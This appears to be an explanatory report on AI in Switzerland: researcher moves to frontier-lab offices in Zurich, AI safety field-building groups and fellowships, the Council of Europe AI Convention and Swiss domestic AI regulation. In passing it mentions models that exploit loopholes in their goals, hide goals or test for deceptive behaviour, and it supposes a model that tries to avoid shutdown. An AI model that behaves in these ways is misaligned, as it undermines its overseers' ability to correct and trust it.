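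Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center, told the NZZ that a large share of the centre's graduates join big technology companies. He considers this a problem for Swiss digital sovereignty because control of the technology ends up in the United States. According to ICTjournal's summary of the NZZ's reporting, no precise figures exist on how many graduates make this move. Krause is well placed to notice a trend among the centre's graduates, but "a large share" could mean a third or three quarters.

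Krause's concern is also different from the concern that safety research is losing people. The effect on safety depends on what people work on and whether outsiders can use and check the results. On Krause's view, a graduate who works on prompt injection at Google in Zurich is a loss to Swiss sovereignty, but that graduate may do more for safety there than at a university, especially if Google publishes the work. Safety research also gains nothing when a graduate stays at ETH Zurich to make language models faster, even though the country keeps that person.

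The evidence on whether these offices draw researchers away from safety work is thin and mixed. The advertised jobs in Zurich are mostly in capabilities, so a safety researcher who wants to join a frontier company without leaving the city may have to change subject. Rando and Debenedetti both kept working on safety or security, but they are easy to find because they are still known for that work. Someone who left a robustness group to work on pre-training would be much harder to spot, so a few examples like these cannot rule out a drain.

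Some of the best-known hires came from other companies rather than universities. Houlsby and the founders of OpenAI's office already worked at Google, and the founders had specialised in computer vision for years. When companies poach such people from one another, salaries rise and universities find it harder to keep their staff, but the number of people working on safety stays the same.

The offices also contribute to local research through internships, joint projects and funding. Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs in 2026, and in 2025 it provided three ETH Zurich doctoral students with grants and mentors. The students presumably benefited, but Google's gift to the center is less than the top salary in Anthropic's Zurich advert and too small to make up for many departures. Google also uses its contact with students to recruit them.

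The offices probably keep some researchers in Switzerland. Graduates who join American companies go either to the Swiss branches or straight to the United States, so without the Zurich branches more of them would presumably leave. Researchers who stay in Zurich can more easily give a guest lecture, advise a student or return to a university later, as Tramèr did after a year in industry. Nobody seems to have measured how often company researchers do any of these things.

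Researchers do seem to be leaving universities for companies, but it remains unproven that safety research in particular is losing people. Even if every departing safety researcher stayed in the field, universities would contribute less to it. Company employees can do excellent safety research, but they usually don't supervise doctoral students and have less freedom to publish attacks that embarrass their employer. If a group the size of Tramèr's lost two or three senior people in a year, its new students would quickly notice the loss.

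## How do people in Switzerland enter AI safety work?

Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich has only eight doctoral students, so most people who want to work on AI safety have to start somewhere else. In Zurich, the obvious place is Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS), a small group that runs courses, talks and meetups. Efforts to bring more people into the field, which also include mentoring and grants, are called field-building. Much of the field-building in Switzerland grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

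### From a first course to a job

ZAIS offers an introductory course called AI Safety Fundamentals. A four-week reading group at EPFL in spring 2026, which sixteen people attended, required little of beginners. According to its event page, *AI Safety Fellowship*, students needed to know the basics of machine learning but nothing about safety. At each session they read for 40 minutes and then discussed the text, with a free dinner and no homework. The first week covered why aligning a model differs from debugging software. Later weeks covered systems that exploit loopholes in their goals, models that might hide goals of their own, and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

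ZAIS also runs AI Futures, a series of evening talks. Zurich AI Safety's *AI Futures Unplugged* describes the series as starting with forecasts of when AI might transform society and ending with concrete ways to get involved. Halfway through the series, the group held an open meetup on a meadow in central Zurich, with board games and no agenda, and 34 people signed up. People who want more technical detail can join the group's paper reading sessions. ZAIS planned a weekend retreat for July 2026 at a youth hostel in Richterswil, on Lake Zurich, which takes more time but lets people get to know possible collaborators.

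The next step is usually a research project, because fellowships and employers want evidence that someone can do research. An ETH Zurich student might write a thesis with a group such as Tramèr's. Others can apply to SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors for part-time projects. EuroSafeAI, a research organisation whose launch in Zurich drew about 70 people, could become another option. Jinesis Lab's *EuroSafeAI Launch Event* lists the organisation's subjects as defending democracy, preventing misuse and the safety of systems with several AI agents.

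A fellowship is a bigger commitment, typically two or three months of full-time, paid research under a mentor. Pivotal, which began in Switzerland and now runs its fellowship in London, pays £6,000 for nine weeks, or £8,000 for senior fellows, according to Pivotal Research (2026). It also covers travel, weekday meals and computing costs, and contributes £2,000 towards housing. Anyone over 18 can apply, with or without a degree. However, many AI safety programmes accept only 1 to 5% of applicants, according to a Pivotal organiser who posts as tobias h.

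Some fellows then get funding to continue their project, and others look for a job. Switzerland has a few employers in the field, including Pour Demain, which does policy work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has desks in Zurich. Many of the other employers are in London or California, so fellows often move abroad.

### From volunteers to a paid director

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) started as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment and has organised talks and courses since 2022. It was still run entirely by volunteers in 2025, when it began looking for one or two directors. Zurich AI Safety (2025) said it had no money for the post yet and asked people to register their interest. It hoped to support student groups in other cities and grow into a national organisation.

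By early 2026, Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) had seven volunteers and enough funding to employ one full-time director for 14 months from May, at 75,000 francs a year. The job advert lists individual career advice first. The director is also expected to manage the volunteers, find ETH Zurich researchers to work with, and look for ways to contribute to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. ZAIS does not seem to have announced who got the job.

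The advert also asks the director to approach experienced staff at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. This makes sense in Zurich, where American technology firms hire many of the local AI graduates. A volunteer with a day job would find it harder to advise dozens of people and check months later what they did than to host a talk.

The post is still precarious, because the contract would run out in mid-2027 and the director's tasks include raising the money to continue. The salary is just over a quarter of the lowest figure in Anthropic's Zurich adverts, so ZAIS needs someone who cares more about the work than the pay. ZAIS could consider only Swiss, EU or EFTA citizens and people who already had a Swiss work permit.

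The director gets a desk at PEAKS, a coworking space in central Zurich that ZAIS shares with Effective Altruism Switzerland and Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of 90,756 francs to Effective Altruism Switzerland for a coworking space in Zurich, presumably PEAKS.

### The conference at ETH Zurich

The Zurich AI Safety Day, on 27 September 2025, began as an idea in a discussion group run by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that offers AI safety courses. BlueDot and ZAIS organised it together, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for it. BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* invited students, senior professionals and start-ups, but the hosts had to approve each registration. More than 350 people applied and over 200 took part. The programme had 14 talks and workshops, and a fair where participants could meet more than 20 organisations, including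 the UK's AI Security Institute. The organisers wanted about 40% of participants to be new to the field, and 36.5% were.

*Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, written by one of the organisers, reports that attendees rated the event 4.63 out of 5 on average and that 80% decided on concrete next steps. Both figures come from a survey answered by 85 people, 34% of those asked, so 80% is 68 people. If nobody else made any plans, the share among everyone asked would be about 27%. The true share is probably higher than that, but it could be below 80% because people who enjoyed a conference are more likely to fill in its survey. Respondents most often valued the one-to-one conversations, which two thirds of them picked.

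The organiser acknowledges several problems. Funding came through only a month before the event, so the team set up the networking app late and some participants had trouble finding the right people to talk to. The printed schedules were already out of date when the team handed them out, and none of the journalists and politicians it invited came. Because ZAIS is a recognised student organisation, it got rooms at ETH Zurich mostly for free. A local performance art group gave the event a "best event" award, choosing it from more than 230 events in the Swiss AI Weeks.

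The follow-up, the Swiss AI Safety Days, was scheduled for 7 and 8 November 2026. *Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026), published in July, announced a target of more than 30 organisations and over 300 participants. It also promised more organisers and an earlier start to planning, which would address the main problems of the first year. It repeated the 80% figure as a share of all participants, without mentioning the response rate. The organisers do not seem to have published attendance or feedback figures for November, so it is unclear whether they met their targets.

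### Lausanne

Lausanne's main AI safety student group, Safe AI Lausanne, describes itself as a commission of Effective Altruism Lausanne, an association at EPFL and the neighbouring University of Lausanne. In March 2026, Safe AI Lausanne started a reading group that meets every other Wednesday and is open to anyone. One session drew seven people, according to its *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026).

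The group can attract a larger audience when it invites well-known speakers. Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Horizons* records that about 70 people came to a panel on safety and innovation in March 2024. The speakers included Carmela Troncoso, an EPFL professor then leading research on language model security for the Swiss AI Initiative, and Sabine Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council. A scientist from the security company Lakera and a co-head of the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, also took part. Students may benefit most from such an evening by meeting a professor who could supervise a project.

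### The fellowship that left Geneva

Switzerland used to have its own research fellowship, a summer programme run by the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) for people who wanted to study threats such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. In 2023 the programme brought them to Geneva. CHERI (2023) offered free accommodation and a shared office with access to the UN library, and particularly wanted people interested in governance because it had contacts among policy organisations there.

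A year later CHERI became Pivotal and moved the fellowship to London.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | CHERI | CHERI | Pivotal | Pivotal |
| Place | Mostly remote | Geneva | London | London |
| Length | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Basic stipend | CHF 6,000 | $5,500 | £5,000 | £6,000 |

When asked about the move to London, Pivotal Research (2024) mainly cited the small number of people working on such risks in Switzerland. It had found that a fellowship cannot easily create a new hub, because the fellows leave after one season. It already expected most mentor meetings to happen online, so London's advantage was the other people in the building.

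This result suggests that Geneva's international organisations may not be enough to attract a research community. It also helps explain why ZAIS wants a year-round director. Pivotal has done well since the move and has 129 alumni from seven cohorts, including those from its years in Switzerland.

### Does field-building work?

Suppose 80 of 100 former fellows work in AI safety. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 20 people, and if all 80 would have, it added nobody. Organisers can fairly easily count how many former fellows work in the field, but they can only estimate how many would have done so without the fellowship.

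The best Swiss evidence on this comes from 2022, when CHERI and similar programmes at Stanford and Cambridge asked their fellows the same questions. At the start, fellows estimated, on average, about an 80% chance that they would spend at least five years working on existential risk, and this average had not measurably risen by the end. CHERI's fellows started less committed and changed their minds more, in both directions. Four became much less likely to pursue such a career, and the largest increase in any programme was also at CHERI.

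CHERI had partly intended this. It advertised in Swiss university newsletters and deliberately accepted some people who knew little about the subject, because it thought a fellowship could make more difference to them. That reasoning seems right, since a programme that admits only committed people will have impressive alumni but may have changed very little. Even the drops are not necessarily failures, because a student who learns in eight weeks that research is a bad fit avoids spending much longer on it. But only 25 people's answers from the first and last surveys could be matched across all three programmes, so the pattern may be partly chance.

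Fellows' later careers are better evidence of whether they enter the field than their intentions. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships including Pivotal, estimates that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety. Its author separately estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, which suggests that fellowships are not mainly a route into building more capable models. However, more than a fifth of the people in the data had done more than one fellowship, so two or three programmes may each take credit for the same career.

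Asking alumni what made the difference can give biased answers. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS, a large research fellowship, warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond and that their view of what MATS did for them is subjective. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, reports a more concrete result in *Summer Research Fellowship*. Most of the researchers it hired over four years had been its summer fellows. The fellowship clearly helps CLR choose staff, though some of those people might have found similar work without it.

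A fairer test would compare what a programme's narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants were doing three years later. The Zurich AI Safety Day had more than 350 applicants for about 200 places, so its organisers could try this if they kept the applications and people agreed to a follow-up. The two groups would not be identical, but the organisers would learn more from comparing them than from another satisfaction score.

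The field may not be able to absorb more beginners. If fellowships reject at least 95% of applicants, another introductory course may mostly increase the number of rejected applicants. It would help more if it produced unusually strong applicants or people with skills the field lacks. ZAIS's plan to approach experienced engineers therefore looks more promising than running more courses for students, because some engineers could go straight into a job or supervise others.

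### One movement and a few funders

Effective altruism has been part of this history from early on. CLR grew out of a foundation based in Basel and later moved to London. Effective Altruism Switzerland provided career advice for ZAIS and applied jointly with it for funding for the director's salary, and the Lausanne group belongs to an effective altruism association. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the rest. It supported the conference and the coworking space, and it recommended two grants totalling $286,500 for CHERI's summer fellowship, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that works with it.

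Under this arrangement, a conference, an office and a fellowship could all lose money in the same year if a single funder changes its priorities. The arrangement could also limit who feels welcome and which problems get attention. ZAIS requires its director to have a solid understanding of "the existential risk perspective", and the last stage of hiring is an hour-long call with its main funder. Someone who cares mainly about discrimination by algorithms or police use of facial recognition might reasonably conclude that the job isn't meant for them.

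The organisers of the Zurich AI Safety Day called it an AI safety conference rather than an effective altruism one because they thought the label would appeal to more people already working in AI. They also argued that a separate conference could give the field its own identity and strengthen its ties with organisations outside effective altruism. The proportion of newcomers suggests that the approach had some success.

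A new label does not change where the funding comes from, though. The research groups at ETH Zurich are in a stronger position because they combine federal money with grants from several unconnected funders. ZAIS could diversify its own funding by persuading a university or a Swiss foundation to pay part of the director's salary after 2027. A funder from outside the movement would also have less reason to accept the movement's assumptions when judging whether the work was worth funding.

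## How did Switzerland shape the Council of Europe's AI convention?

The Council of Europe's AI Convention is the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence, and a Swiss official, Thomas Schneider, chaired the committee that negotiated it. Critics partly blame him for a text that places few obligations on companies. He and other negotiators reply that a stricter text would have kept out the countries that produce most AI. Schneider seems to have influenced how governments negotiated more than what the largest of them would accept.

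### From feasibility study to treaty

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a temporary committee, CAHAI, to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI finished its work in December 2021, and the member states' governments then told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft the treaty. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the governments wanted a text "conducive to innovation" and built around "general common principles".

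Schneider, who runs international relations at OFCOM, chaired the new committee from April 2022 to September 2024. The committee first met in Rome on 4 April 2022, received a first draft less than three months later, and began negotiating in January 2023, according to Schneider's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024).

All 46 Council of Europe member states could take part in the negotiations, and the European Commission represented the EU. Eleven other states joined as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. They could argue for changes but had no vote. Another 68 observers came from civil society and industry.

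The committee adopted the text on 14 March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Schneider counts 36 countries as signing that day, including the 27 EU members, for which the EU signed once. The other nine included the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Switzerland signed almost seven months later, on 27 March 2025, after the Federal Council had decided how it wanted to regulate AI at home.

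By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, at least three of them member states. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

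### What the treaty requires

The treaty places duties on states (Council of Europe, 2024), so a person harmed by an AI system would rely on whatever laws and authorities their own country uses to meet those duties.

Suppose a city's welfare office uses AI to flag possible benefit fraud, and a claimant loses her payments. Article 3 covers the system because a public authority runs it, and would also cover it if a private contractor ran it for the city. Under Article 14, the country must ensure that someone documents the system and its use, that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which according to the explanatory report should include human oversight, such as a person reviewing the decision. If she was dealing with a chatbot, the country should also try to ensure that someone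 told her so.

Articles 7 to 13 set out the principles behind these rules: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The wording is loose; for example, states must take measures on reliability "as appropriate".

Article 16 requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is and continue throughout a system's life. They must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after major changes.

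The same article requires each state to consider whether it needs to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the final treaty itself bans none. Three weeks before the committee adopted the text, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) had reported that the Council of Europe was calling for a global ban on practices such as mass surveillance, and quoted Schneider on the "clear signal" the treaty would send.

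Negotiators found it harder to write rules on democracy than on human rights. David Fairchild, the head of Canada's delegation, said at a June 2024 panel that they had few precedents for a binding duty to uphold democracy and had to go back to basic principles (EuroDIG Wiki, *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights*, 2024). Schneider said on the same panel that it would be impossible for the Swiss state to tell the media what is true. Article 5 therefore requires measures that "seek to" protect democratic processes and people's ability to form opinions freely, and leaves the choice of measures to each state.

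Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. The treaty has no court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Many articles let a state "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws already meet the treaty's requirements may not need new ones.

### HUDERIA

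Article 16 does not prescribe a method for assessing risk, so the Committee on AI developed an optional one, HUDERIA, from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as guidance without legal effect that public bodies and companies can adapt or use in part.

A city that wants to use AI to shortlist job applicants might follow it like this:

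1. The city studies the system and its setting, a stage called context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. It discovers that the model learned from past hiring decisions in which few applicants over 50 got interviews. What it finds here determines how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. For software that only books interview rooms, the city could probably do very little more.
2. It talks to people whom the system could affect, such as older applicants, and asks them what might go wrong.
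3. It rates each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people affected, whether anyone can undo it, and its probability. Wrongly rejecting an applicant is hard to undo once someone else has the job.
4. It decides how to reduce the harm and how to compensate or help people who suffer it anyway. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*, which also uses recruitment as its example, mentions adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls.

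The city then repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change, for instance when the supplier retrains the model.

The committee adopted this general method in November 2024, two months after Schneider's term as chair ended. It adopted the first detailed materials, which help users work through COBRA, at its last meeting a year later, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025). A successor committee is preparing the remaining materials, including advice for governments that buy AI. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that several organisations applying for observer status with that committee said they used HUDERIA or drew on it. Applicants had an obvious reason to mention HUDERIA, so their statements are weak evidence of how widely it is used.

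### The dispute over private companies

Negotiators disagreed most over whether the treaty should cover private companies as well as public authorities. If a bank's software wrongly refused the benefit claimant a loan, she would have much the same problem as she had with the welfare office.

The United States proposed having no binding rules for the private sector. In January 2024, American lobby groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken that such rules would endanger their country's lead in AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States, arguing that treaties of this kind traditionally protect people against the state. More than 90 NGOs and academics, including AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, signed an open letter asking governments to cover both the public and private sectors. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank, told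 Swissinfo that private companies pose the greatest threat in AI.

Before the last round of talks in early 2024, the draft contained two options. The final text follows neither exactly.

| | Opt-out | Opt-in | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | EU, civil society | United States, Switzerland | Adopted as a compromise |
| Do the treaty's detailed rules apply to companies? | Yes, unless a state exempts them temporarily | No, unless a state chooses to apply them | Only if a state chooses to apply them |
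| What must a state do otherwise? | Review the exemption after a few years | "Seek to ensure" adequate measures | Address the risks by "other appropriate measures" |

Under the final Article 3, every state "shall address" the risks from private companies, which is firmer than seeking to ensure something. But each state chooses how, and must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take other measures. Under the explanatory report, those measures can include voluntary ones, so a government could ask a bank to follow an industry code and argue that it had done its duty.

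The Dutch database lists only three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's rules to companies, the EU will do the same through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Switzerland made no declaration when it signed, so it has to make one when it ratifies.

The compromise is closer to what the US and Switzerland wanted than to what the EU wanted, because a state can leave companies outside the detailed rules indefinitely. This concession matters less in the EU, where the AI Act already covers companies that operate in its market. People in countries without such a law, including Switzerland, lost the most.

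### The national security exemption

A state does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private company carries them out. The treaty excludes national defence entirely, following the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The exemption depends on what a system is used for. The convention applies if police use facial recognition to find a burglar, but probably not if an intelligence service uses the same software to follow a suspected foreign spy. The service must still respect democratic institutions and international human rights law, which in Europe includes the European Convention on Human Rights. But the AI Convention's rules on documentation, complaints and risk assessment would not protect the person under surveillance.

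Civil society groups objected to the treaty's national security exemption before and after its adoption. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on an international law blog, calls it a "blanket exemption". The trade publication SecurityWeek argues that a country can define almost anything as national security in tense times. "Blanket" is a little strong, because ordinary police work stays covered and human rights law still applies. SecurityWeek's criticism is harder to answer, because a government will normally be the first to decide whether its own activity concerns national security, and outsiders may never learn enough to disagree.

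It is less clear which governments wanted the national security exemption than which wanted to exempt companies. The United States can't have been the only one that wanted it, because the EU's AI Act also excludes systems used solely for national security.

### Was a weak text the price of a wide treaty?

SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as doubting that anyone can effectively enforce the convention's principles and obligations because they are so "fraught with caveats". At the June 2024 panel, Wolfgang Benedek, a law professor at the University of Graz, asked what a binding treaty adds if a state can meet its obligations through companies' self-regulation.

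Fairchild answered that a limited treaty was better than none and that governments could add protocols later. He compared the treaty to a requirement to have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, said that some countries did not want detailed international rules before they had national ones, and that accepting very general principles was the only way to keep their support. Spain had wanted more, including a specific bill of rights for AI, so he was accepting a weaker text than his own delegation had sought.

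Schneider argues that the treaty should include non-European states because they develop most AI systems. A treaty without them might have been stricter, but it would have added little inside the EU, which was already passing the AI Act. Stoyanova likewise argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that understanding the treaty's scope requires considering where governments negotiated it.

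Five of the eleven non-European participants (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed the convention, but so far none has ratified it. American ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and before the talks ended Swissinfo had already described that as very unlikely. European governments weakened the text partly to accommodate the United States, which may never be bound by it.

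Canada and Israel told the successor committee in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification. South Korea and Egypt asked to become observers on the committee and called the treaty a valuable reference for their own policies. Countries can draw on a treaty without joining it, and general principles make this easier. If Canada or Japan ratifies, the compromise will look better.

### How much did the chair decide?

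The chair of a treaty negotiation can influence who speaks, which proposals remain in the draft and when delegates have to compromise. Schneider told Swissinfo that he acted as a moderator and was not allowed to give his own opinion. When in doubt, he kept a proposed amendment in the document even if he was sure it would not win a majority.

The preamble to the Council of Europe draft of December 2023 had several alternative passages in square brackets about the misuse of AI. One condemned repression by "some States", often using private companies' tools. The final preamble opposes using AI for repression but mentions neither those states nor the companies. Finding such wording is typical work for a chair and the officials who assist him, though it is unclear who proposed this version.

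Governments drafted the text in closed meetings, while NGOs could comment and propose changes in separate plenary sessions. Schneider defended this arrangement, saying that delegates need to feel comfortable enough to compromise. It may well have helped them finish on time, but participants told Swissinfo that NGOs could not reopen deals that governments had already made. Civil society had taken part in the Council of Europe's negotiations on data protection rules, so closed drafting was a choice, and Schneider at least supported it.

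He also openly favoured a global treaty. He said on the 2024 panel that he and the secretariat were convinced it should reach beyond Europe, despite "hard fights" over the question. He told Swissinfo that this was part of his mandate. Swissinfo objected that the committee's terms of reference called for a global view of the subject and did not require as many signatures as possible. Both have a point, because the Council of Europe's governments had let the outsiders in and asked for general principles, but those decisions did not settle how much to give up for an American signature.

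The most serious accusation came from anonymous sources quoted by the news site Euractiv, who said that Schneider and the secretariat had promoted the arguments of the United States and other observers while putting opposing ones aside. Schneider called this unfair and said that every side accused him of neglecting its position. Hernández Ramos later praised Schneider's work warmly. This is some evidence in Schneider's favor, since Spain had wanted a stronger text, but Hernández Ramos was speaking on a panel that Schneider moderated.

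Switzerland made the accusation easier to believe because its delegation supported the opt-in, as the United States did, while a Swiss official was chair. The delegation and the chair have formally separate roles, and a country can still take positions when one of its officials is chair. Euractiv also suggested that a diplomatic success would help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister, become the Council of Europe's secretary general. Berset got the post in 2024, but nobody has shown that the treaty helped him or that his candidacy affected Schneider's work.

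The chair could not have forced this compromise on the EU, whose 27 members held more than half of the 46 votes. Observers had no vote. The EU could have held out for its preferred text and risked losing the Americans, but it chose to accept a weaker one.

The EU also largely determined the timing. Hernández Ramos said that the EU could not agree to the convention before it had its own AI law. Fairchild often argued in the negotiations that an international treaty did not need to wait for an EU law. Schneider's committee adopted the convention on 14 March 2024, the day after the European Parliament approved the AI Act.

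The best-supported claim for Swiss influence is therefore that Schneider helped keep very different governments in the talks and led them to an agreement in about fourteen months. Hernández Ramos admitted that he had doubted they would succeed. A chair who cared less about American participation might have pressed Washington harder to accept rules for private companies, but the EU would still have had to decide whether to let the Americans leave.

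Schneider remains involved as vice-chair of the successor committee, under Hernández Ramos. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, he presented Switzerland as a bridge-builder in AI governance in a speech in India and cited the Strasbourg negotiations. That is a fair description of his work as chair, but not of the Swiss delegation's position on companies.

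### What about highly capable models?

The treaty's definition of an AI system includes the most capable models, but no article deals with them specifically. The treaty sets no threshold above which a developer must meet extra requirements, and it lists no dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

If a frontier AI company found during development that its new model tried to avoid being shut down, the company would probably have no duty under the treaty. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 25 asks governments to share information about risks that arise in research, but the governments would first have to know about those risks. Companies also use powerful models internally before releasing them,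 and the treaty leaves open whether such models have been "made available for use".

Article 16 becomes relevant once the model is on the market. Whether the company must assess the risks depends on how its government chose to deal with the private sector. The United States, where several leading developers are based, has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the treaty does not currently require it to do anything about those developers.

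The passage closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers is in the explanatory report. It recommends that, where appropriate, a system that makes or strongly influences decisions affecting human rights should have built-in limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. This is a sensible description of human control, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty and offers no method for checking whether a model would stay within such limits.

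Governments could use the convention as a basis for stricter rules, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Amending the text would be slow, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A separate protocol might be easier if a smaller group of countries wanted to go further. Swiss members of parliament have asked their government to start work at the 2027 Geneva summit on a treaty about severe AI risks, something this convention does not provide.

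## How is Switzerland regulating AI at home?

The Swiss government plans to implement the Council of Europe's AI Convention by amending existing laws and encouraging voluntary measures, rather than passing a general AI law like the EU's AI Act. It chose this approach in February 2025 but has not yet published a draft, so people harmed by an AI system still depend on laws that mostly don't mention AI. The plan is mainly about fundamental rights and barely covers the most capable models.

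### The February 2025 decision

In 2019 a federal working group found that existing law was in principle adequate for AI, although some uses needed clarification. That finding looked dated after ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, and in November 2023 the Federal Council asked officials to compare ways of regulating AI. The result, OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), set three aims: to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, to protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and to increase public trust in AI.

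The overview describes three approaches, each going further than the last, and the second has two versions. The table applies them to a bank that uses software to decide on loans.

| Approach | Main idea | Likely effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Continue sector by sector | No general AI rules | Existing law, plus any new banking or data protection rules |
| Ratify the convention, minimum version | Heavier duties for the state than for companies | Some new duties, lighter than a public authority's |
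| Ratify the convention, extensive version | Similar duties for both | Roughly the same duties as a public authority |
| Ratify the convention and follow the AI Act | The same conditions for AI products as in the EU | EU-style requirements, since the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk |

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose the middle approach. OFCOM says any changes to the law should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Federal Council says separate work on AI in sectors such as healthcare and transport continues. The decision seems closer to the minimum version than the extensive one, but how much private companies must do will depend on the draft.

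The three aims give the drafters little help with that question. Economic freedom is a fundamental right in Switzerland, so the bank's freedom to automate its lending falls under the same aim as an applicant's protection from discrimination. Almost any balance between the two would fit the aims.

OFCOM's overview of 20 countries found that no single approach had prevailed, and that very few countries outside the EU had binding laws specifically on AI by autumn 2024. This is a reasonable argument for caution, since a small country that waits can copy what works elsewhere. But most of the countries compared at least had a national AI strategy or action plan, and Switzerland did not.

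The overview also covers only federal law. Cantons run most police forces, schools and public hospitals, so many public uses of AI that affect people most come under 26 sets of cantonal rules. The convention will bind the whole country once Switzerland ratifies it, and the cantons will probably have to change some of their own laws too.

### The work since

The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the bill. It held a working conference on the project on 27 October 2025 and prepared factsheets on gaps in Swiss law for the event. OFCOM says the draft covers transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

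Supervision may be the hardest of these to agree on. According to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*, the government is weighing state supervision against co-regulation, in which an industry regulates itself under government oversight. For loan software, for example, a state authority might inspect banks directly. Under co-regulation, a banking association might write the rules and check its own members, and the authority would step in only if that failed.

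The voluntary measures are further along. In February 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, chaired a meeting at which people from the media and energy industries presented ideas for how their industries could regulate themselves. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that participants from politics, business, academia and civil society broadly welcomed combining a law with voluntary measures, because a law usually takes several years, while an industry can adopt a code of conduct much sooner.

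OFCOM produced two documents for this part of the plan, and the government took note of them on 28 October 2026, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). One is a survey of what federal agencies are doing about AI in their sectors. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write a code of conduct, with sample text at three levels of detail.

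A code can help an industry that already wants to behave well but doesn't know what to write. A broadcaster might use the sample text to decide when to label synthetic voices. But the companies most likely to cause harm are the least likely to adopt a strict code, and a rejected loan applicant normally can't enforce one. The codes will also exist for years before any law does, so opponents of a law could cite them as proof that it is unnecessary.

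The consultation on the law has slipped from the end of 2026 to spring 2027. Consultations must last at least three months, so this one will probably still be open, or have only just closed, when Geneva hosts the AI summit in June. Switzerland elects a new parliament in October 2027, so the people who debate the bill may differ from those now making demands about it.

### A refused loan or job

If a bank's software rejects a loan application without any employee looking at it, Article 21 of the Federal Act on Data Protection requires the bank to tell the applicant that the decision was automated. The applicant can then explain their position and ask for a person to review the decision. Article 25 also lets them ask for the logic behind it. The reviewer may still refuse the loan, because a bank has no general duty to lend.

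Article 21 doesn't apply if the applicant expressly agreed to an automated decision, and a bank could ask for that agreement in its application form. The article also covers only decisions that software makes alone. If an employee genuinely considers the application but gives great weight to the software's score, the bank has no duty under Article 21 to tell the applicant about the score.

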